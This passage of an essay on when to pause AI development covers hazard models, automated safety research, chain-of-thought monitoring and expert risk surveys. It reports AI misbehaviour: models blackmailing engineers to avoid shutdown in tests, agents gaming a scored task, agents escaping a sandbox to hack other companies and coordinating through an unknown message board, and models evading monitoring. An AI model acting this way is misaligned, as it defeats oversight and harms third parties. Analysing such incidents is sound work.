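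| Danger builds up | Chips and algorithms accumulate; people wait longer for AI that could protect them | Long halts; for protection, late ones too |
| Controls go wrong | Rules add paperwork without adding safety; enforcement leads toward totalitarian rule; a brief halt becomes a permanent ban | Halts run by governments, especially long ones |
| Rivalry and hardship grow | The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value; a recession turns people against one another | Any public campaign; long halts |
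| Politics turns against safety | An early pause looks pointless; ignored warnings discredit the people who gave them; some campaigners become violent; the industry closes ranks and sidelines safety researchers | Early halts and early campaigns |

Several of these dangers come from campaigning for a pause, so they could occur even if no pause followed. For example, rival governments might race harder after hearing how powerful AI could become, and a company might cut its safety team's influence to resist regulation. Preparing for a slowdown carries some of the same risks, though quiet technical work on verification probably carries fewer than a mass movement.

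Bostrom calls these outcomes plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. He also thinks a failed campaign could do some good, such as making governments more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative. The pause he prefers, in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, avoids most of the dangers in the table but gives defenders and safety researchers only as much time as the leader can spare.

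## Whether delay buys more safety early or late

Delay makes AI safer only if researchers use the time to learn something that protects the models built afterwards. Bostrom expects a month of delay to improve safety most once AGI exists and researchers can study it, but Scher and colleagues expect waiting to be far more dangerous by then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines both considerations in one economic model, so readers can see what each side has to assume.

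### A model of the final phase

Gan's model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Many people put the risk much lower, and the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10%. A lower risk reduces the benefit of a pause but doesn't change the best date for it if research is equally productive.

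A developer in the model divides its computing power among customers (45% at full speed), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). Its total computing power doubles every six months.

Danger comes from operating a model, which has another chance to do harm every month, and from training a stronger one that nobody understands yet. A pause stops the danger from training, but the existing model remains dangerous. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion:

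monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly hazard from operating the current model, *k* is the hazard from each unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.7 in *S* halves the hazard. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a 1 − e^(−*H*) chance of catastrophe, so a total of 1.386 gives a 75% chance.

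Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan derives this figure from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a government cap on each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats the cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research must be to produce that reduction. Because Gan assumes that a pause works, the model is useful only for comparing pauses at different dates.

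### What a month is worth

A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the future hazard it removes exceeds the hazard people face while they learn. For a short pause, the net benefit per month is

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month of delay removes about 0.117 of the 1.386. As capability grows, *w* rises and *A* shrinks. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good.

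The developer can learn faster by moving its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause. This raises safety research's share of computing power elevenfold, from 5% to 55%, but knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast because of diminishing returns. A 12-month pause of this kind at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, from 75% to 15%. By Gan's formula, the same pause cuts it by about 44 points if it starts in month 12 and 25 if it starts in month 15. The benefit falls because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when AI is speeding up its own development.

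These results conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause once the system exists, mainly because waiting carries different risks in the two models. In Bostrom's model, all the risk from AI falls at launch, so a finished AGI is harmless while researchers study it. In Gan's scenario, holding the strongest AI model for one month just before the end would carry a risk of more than 40%. A developer that could reliably contain its AI model would face a much smaller risk, and a late pause would look much better.

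### When to learn first

A later pause has two advantages. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, because researchers can study the faults that matter and use better AI to help them. What they learn also has less time to go out of date before the most dangerous models arrive. But knowledge gained early protects people for more of the way to AGI, and the model they have to live with during an early pause is less dangerous.

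Gan derives an exact rule for choosing between two dates for a pause. The later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives from then on outweighs the protection lost between the two dates plus any extra hazard during the pause. The table applies the rule to a 12-month pause in which the computing used to advance capabilities is moved to safety work. After the pause, the developer follows its original path a year late.

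| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

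Learning first is best, or within a few hundredths of a point of best, unless research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Tripled productivity alone makes no difference because a year of learning at the start already removes 89% of the later hazard, leaving little for better research to remove. A short pause leaves much more. For a one-month pause with tripled productivity and no fading, the best start under Gan's formula is about ten months in, though the gain over pausing at once is only about half a point.

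Pausing too late also loses more points than pausing too early. A developer that pauses at once loses 3 points if both forces apply, while one that waits until month 9.2 loses about 9 if neither does. The gap narrows if AI develops more slowly. If the same stretch takes 36 months and both forces apply, the best time to start the pause is month 26, and pausing at once loses 6 points.

"Early" in this model means early in the final phase, and people who want to stop now would stop before that phase begins. The model does not cover that earlier period, but its logic still applies. If there is almost no danger of catastrophe before AI can automate software engineering, a pause today and a pause at that point protect the same dangerous period. The later pause is better if research has become even slightly more productive by then, or if today's knowledge fades at all. The case for stopping now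 has to rest on other grounds, such as the time it takes to arrange a halt, the difficulty of telling when the final phase has begun, or a belief that today's models could already cause a catastrophe.

### Limits on danger and on delay

A government may also want to cap the monthly hazard, which can change the best date to pause. In the last row of the table, where both forces are at work, a cap of 0.15 a month allows only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the developer pauses earlier, its knowledge fades too much to protect the final models, and by any later date it has already exceeded the cap.

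Gan's main scenario uses a stricter cap of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and allows at most 12 months of delay so that a rival cannot take the lead. None of the pauses in the table meets this cap, so the developer also has to devote more computing power to safety after it resumes. It can do this because its computing power quadruples in a year, after which following its original path takes one eighth of the total instead of half. If it spends the whole first year on safety research and then gives safety everything that development does not need, it can keep within both limits, provided that research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep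 within both limits.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. A rule that cut capability research to 7.7% of computing power would stretch the 18 months to 30 and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the developer would resume with more computing power and pass through the dangerous stages faster. This result treats overhang as a benefit, but the faster catch-up could add risk if the danger of training stronger models rose more than in proportion to the speed of development, which is the usual worry about overhang.

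### Whether stronger models speed up safety research

The best evidence that later research is more productive comes from AI agents that do the research themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which tested ways to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers each method closed. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

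The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, with about half a billion and four billion parameters. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some cheated by keeping lucky runs or working out the hidden answers from changes in their score. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that they had not used to develop it. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, but either way it has not yet made the larger model safer.

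A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came closer to the real task. In it, agents trained models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and seeking power. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour, and their methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Their methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. They tried about 150 methods for most of the behaviours, while the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

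In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, while the version of Opus that Anthropic released closed 72%. If weaker models can keep doing this for stronger ones, safety research could speed up along with AI. But the score covered only the ten chosen behaviours, and Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

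These experiments do not compare successive models on the same safety problem, so they cannot show how quickly productivity is rising. Anthropic has compared successive models on a different kind of research, speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. This shows that AI is improving very quickly at research whose results are easy to score, which includes much of the work of making AI more capable. Without a pause, then, better AI may not help safety catch up.

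Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could test an idea in about 30 minutes, but harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Researchers may need many such runs to see them. Answers to some safety questions also can't be scored reliably. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that people checking an automated researcher's work on such questions could miss its mistakes. Stronger AI may therefore speed up the easy parts of safety research far more than the hard parts.

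Pachocki argues from history that safety and capability advance together. Besides the monitoring of written reasoning, his main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It made early AI assistants more useful and better behaved. His examples show that some safety methods can't be developed until the models they apply to exist. But researchers could still have much to learn from the models they already have, so the examples don't show that progress on safety requires building stronger ones.

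### How long safety knowledge lasts

Monitoring models' written reasoning illustrates both reasons to wait. It became possible only once models reasoned in words, and it is now becoming less useful as those models improve.

The method depends on developers rewarding a model only for its results and never for how its reasoning reads, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users partly to avoid later pressure to make that reasoning look better. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the method a "fragile opportunity" in the full title of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warned that different training methods or simply larger models might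 weaken it.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning, and gives three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line they wanted to keep between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented their weakness at this as a safeguard. Third, models can now do much more without writing any reasoning down.

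This is a clear case of knowledge going out of date quickly, since o1-preview came out only in September 2024. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair the method, perhaps by combining it with monitors that read a model's internal activity, but he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring. The loss also makes a late pause less productive, because researchers would have to study the strongest models with a weaker tool.

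Alignment training can also become outdated. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for chatbots. In tests where the model acted on its own and used software tools, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because the old training had not prepared the model for this kind of work.

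The researchers then compared ways to close the gap. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations like the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on situations so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. This kind of training can leave developers worse informed than before, because it reduces the misbehaviour they were measuring without fixing the underlying problem.

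A less direct method generalized better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This training matched the best result on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

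Teaching a model reasons and principles therefore seems to have a more lasting effect than teaching it the right answer to a particular test, but it is not a general solution. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it in only a few kinds of situation. Lindsey wrote this seven months after the study by Kutasov and colleagues, so their methods had evidently not solved the problem even at Anthropic.

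The evidence suggests that the last row of Gan's table is closer to the truth than the first, where productivity stays constant and knowledge never fades, though nobody knows whether "tripled" and "half" are close to right. That modestly strengthens the case for pausing some way into the final phase. It doesn't support waiting until the end, because even in the last row the best time to start is month 9.2 of 18.

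### Why nobody has measured the rate

To use Gan's model with real data, researchers would need to know by what fraction a month of safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured. The available studies measure other things, such as scores on a labelling task, rates of blackmail in invented stories and the share of a benchmark gap that a method closes. An agent that closes 97% of such a gap has not necessarily removed 97% of the danger, because the remaining 3% could contain the failures that matter most, or the benchmark could have little to do with those failures.

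The risk of losing control of superintelligence is harder to measure than ordinary risks, which cause accidents often enough to count. Engineers can, for example, compare crash deaths before and after they introduce seat belts. Minor AI incidents are a poor substitute for this kind of data, because a safety method may stop clumsy misbehaviour but not an AI that waits until it can succeed. Models that recognise tests make the problem worse, since they may behave well only when they are being tested.

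Researchers could still measure the two forces in Gan's model separately. To see whether stronger models make safety research more productive, they could give each new generation of models the same unsolved safety problem and the same budget, then check the results on a large model. To see how quickly safety knowledge becomes outdated, they could apply last year's safety methods, unchanged, to this year's models and measure how much protection they still provide. Both tests would narrow the range of assumptions about when to pause, though neither would give the chance of catastrophe. Developers could begin now without slowing down, and would learn most if they kept the same problems and methods from one generation to the next.

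## Whether acting early wins or loses political support

Knowing the best month for a pause is useless if nobody will agree to pause then. Support for stopping tends to grow as the danger becomes visible, but waiting for that support leaves less time to act.

David Collingridge described an older form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the AI version the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures. If they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late for any measure to work.

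Both accounts are mainly about what people know, but a stop also needs political support, which can lag well behind knowledge. Collingridge's remedy was to rely less on forecasts and keep technologies easy to correct. For AI, that would mean building the means to stop before most people agree that one is necessary.

### A worked example

Suppose campaigners can make one serious attempt to stop AI development and must choose among three dates. The figures in this table are invented.

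| Date of the attempt | Chance of enough support | Chance that a stop is still in time | Chance of a stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Late | 60% | 20% | 12% |

The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes that support doesn't depend on how much time is really left. The product is highest for the middle date. Moving from the early date to the middle one triples support and lowers the chance of being in time by only about a quarter. Moving from the middle date to the late one doubles support but lowers that chance by more than two thirds.

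This result is sensitive to the assumed 20% chance that a late stop would be in time. If that chance were 40%, waiting to stop would be the best choice, with a 24% chance of success. Early preparation could improve the odds of stopping in time by that much, and so make waiting more reasonable, because governments that have already worked out how to verify a halt need less time to start one.

Real campaigners also don't know which of the three dates they have reached. They can follow support in the polls but can't see how much time is left, so waiting for more support will often look better than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that some people in 2023 wanted to save a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research. The blog's author thinks that time has come, because although AI will be even more helpful in a year,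 that is true every year, and "at some point it will be too late".

Campaigners who fail can usually try again. Suppose they make an early attempt and, if it fails, a second one at the middle date. Their overall chance of success depends on how the first failure affects later support.

| Support at the middle date after an early failure | Chance of a stop in time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% |
| 15% | 19.0% |
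| 30% (no change) | 28.4% |
| 40% | 34.7% |

Waiting for the middle date gives a 21% chance, so the early attempt is worth making unless its failure would cut later support from 30% to below about 18%. A mild backlash wouldn't make the early attempt a mistake, because it might also have succeeded.

The calculation counts any halt that starts in time as a success, so it overstates the value of early attempts if an early halt wouldn't last. Suppose an early pause always ended before the middle date, and people then had to win support for another one. Apart from what researchers learned during it, the early pause would help only if it left support above 30%. The effect on later support matters far more for a short pause than for a halt that lasts.

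### Whether a pause uses up support or builds it

Bostrom worries that if a pause came too early, people would decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. They might be wrong, because a pause that prevented a disaster can look the same afterwards as one that was never needed. He also fears that people who call for a pause will lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

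The 2023 open letter is a small test of that last fear. Developers ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later the heads of several leading companies endorsed a slowdown. The letter evidently did not discredit the idea for good, although any support it lost could have returned because AI has advanced so much since then.

Grace expects a successful pause to build support. She thinks much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless because people believe nobody can stop technological progress, and that a pause would prove them wrong. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) is consistent with this view. Just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe, yet most still expected someone to build superhuman AI. However, the institute campaigns for a pause, and the survey doesn't show that people would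 become more active after seeing one succeed.

One reader of Grace's post thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. The reader thought a pause could backfire if the immediate risk was low, especially if China caught up in the meantime or the industry could argue, probably correctly, that the pause had done little for safety. On this view, supporters could more easily defend an early pause if developers had used it to fix a serious fault or build a monitoring system, even if no disaster had been close.

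### The Covid comparison

Grace also argues that doing something once makes it much easier to do again. Another reader replied that Covid suggests otherwise. The reader assumed that before 2020 people agreed in the abstract that a pandemic could justify strict measures. The reader thought that agreement fell once governments imposed the measures, that more people seem to judge them harshly in retrospect, and that opponents have had years to organise. The reader did accept that scientists had learned from the pandemic.

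Other readers replied that lockdowns disrupted ordinary life, while a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people. They also said that in the next pandemic a government could build on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and production of Covid vaccines.

These are personal impressions, but they point to a gap in Grace's argument. A first attempt can improve a government's ability to act even as it makes voters less willing to allow it. Practice with AI pauses might similarly produce trained inspectors and good monitoring, but not the political support to use them again.

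Covid is a poor test of acting early, though, because people were already dying when governments imposed lockdowns. If the readers' impressions are right, it suggests that even visible danger may not sustain support for a measure that burdens ordinary people heavily. A two-week pause in training would hardly affect them, but a long halt could do much more harm. Axios reports that a record third of US wealth depends on the stock market, and much of the market's value now depends on hopes for AI.

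### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and access began to return on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

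The withdrawal supports part of Grace's case because it showed that a government could take a leading model off the market within a day. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the October analysis in Lawfare describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

But officials acted over security concerns, and Anthropic could go on developing new models. Using this power gave the government practice at restricting AI, but it did not make the administration more willing to slow AI down. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump was still resisting a slowdown in October because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

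### The July incident and OpenAI's pause

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios named two victims, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. In August Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the victims were Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI had not named. OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that the company didn't know about.

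OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and work on products continued. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

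Another reason besides the attack was OpenAI's evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that it says played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Forlini, that framework committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. This is modest evidence for preparing early. OpenAI adopted the rule before it had a model that dangerous, when the commitment was easy to make, and the rule still had some influence after it became harder to keep.

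The pause also left OpenAI better equipped to stop again. Under its new procedures, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Grace's argument implies that a first pause will lead to monitoring and procedures like these.

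Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the pause. It said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need one if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra by early September, about a month after deciding that the model might be critically dangerous.

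Opinion inside the companies changed much more than their release schedules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited a source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic and Meta had also reported similar escapes in internal tests, and the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of rival companies published their joint statement on pacing AI development, and by mid-September several chief executives had endorsed a slower pace.

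These events are good evidence that visible danger can raise support quickly, at least among people who understand what went wrong. They don't show whether a pause builds support or uses it up, because the danger and the pause came at the same time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for more slowdowns less than three weeks after the company announced the pause, so the pause did not turn him against slowing down, but he might have called for more slowdowns even without it.

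### What the public wants

The incident had no comparable effect on the general public. In February, 63% of US adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A YouGov (2026) poll in early May put the figure at 71%. In late September, two months after the incident became public, 64% gave a similar answer to the polling centre AP-NORC, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently, and 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the September poll gave an opinion. The figures show no sign of a jump, though they can't rule out a small change.

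Some people may have become more worried without changing their answer about the pace of AI development. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap between left and right is also widening. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

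If slowing AI becomes a cause of the left, one government may start a slowdown and the next may cancel it. Slowing AI has not become a cause of the left yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, and 39% of all adults trusted neither party to handle it well.

Majorities of the public favoured a slower pace well before the July incident, but this did not produce a slowdown. In the worked example, "enough support" must therefore mean support from the people who can order a halt. Voters can influence those people, but only if they care enough about AI to choose a candidate based on the issue, and a majority in a poll cannot show that they do.

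Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, in September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Tighter controls on who can use a model might satisfy someone with that worry, without any limit on training the next one.

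Safety standards are also easy to favour when the question mentions no cost. Polls on data centres, which house the chips that train and run AI, give a better idea of how cost changes opinion. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. A slowdown could lose support just as fast if people came to believe that they would lose savings, jobs or medical treatments because of it.

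For now, concern about electricity costs is adding to public opposition to the industry. In a Quinnipiac poll from March, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). This is weak evidence that people want to stop AGI, because their reasons were mostly local, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use. A company could win many of them over by paying for its own power supply, or avoid them by building elsewhere, and neither would slow AI much. A campaign for a national slowdown therefore can't count on these people's support if their electricity bills are no longer at risk.

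Local campaigns against data centres could still build support in the way Grace expects, because people who block a data centre see that they can stop something a powerful industry wants. If she is right, support for national limits on AI should grow faster in towns that reject a data centre than in similar towns where nobody proposed one. Pollsters could test this without waiting for an AI pause.

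## How disagreement among researchers affects coordination

Officials who are deciding whether to halt AI development will ask researchers how great the danger is, and they will get very different answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently). Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, says 10 to 20%. These people do not all define catastrophe the same way, but definitions alone cannot explain so wide a gap.

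### What the surveys found

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. One group, which tends to want AGI sooner, sees AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that its users can always turn off. The other expects advanced AI to act as an agent that may resist control.

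Even so, 78% of the respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because someone who thinks the risk is real but exaggerated may well support safety research and oppose a halt.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. A basic idea in AI safety is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. According to Field's abstract, 21% of experts had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

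In Field's survey, experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Worry may have led people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Respondents' views hardly changed when Field gave them short passages to read, including some that argued for taking AI risk seriously. Better explanations alone will therefore probably not get researchers to agree. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

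Larger surveys give conflicting impressions, partly because they ask different questions. The best known is the 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

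Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey by Grace and her colleagues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already feared extinction. Grace and her colleagues also urge caution, because AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

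O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 AI researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use, misinformation or job losses, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The 3% does not contradict the earlier survey, though O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the focus on extinction. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and is certain that criminals will misuse AI could easily name criminal misuse rather than extinction. O'Donovan's team also did its fieldwork in June and July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Grace ran another round of her own survey that year, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described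 the results as forthcoming.

Newer panels have not produced a common figure either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds, the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. These numbers are much higher than the usual estimates of extinction because Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

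In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its own panel of AI experts. In the resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031. That is lower than the 21.5% in the other study, even though the threshold here was 50 deaths rather than a million. The estimates evidently depend a great deal on which experts are asked and how.

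The institute also asked experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of the century. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Two researchers who agree on how dangerous advanced AI would be can therefore disagree about stopping just because one expects it sooner.

### Why the disagreement lasts

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to resolve the dispute by bringing the two sides together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes its project from spring 2023, in which 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, while the worried participants were specialists in the field.

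The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their change. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so the gap did not come from misunderstanding. The groups also agreed about the technology, with both seeing about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

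The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so this small group may have been less willing to change their minds than researchers in general. But participants in such projects often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported a clear change of belief on either side.

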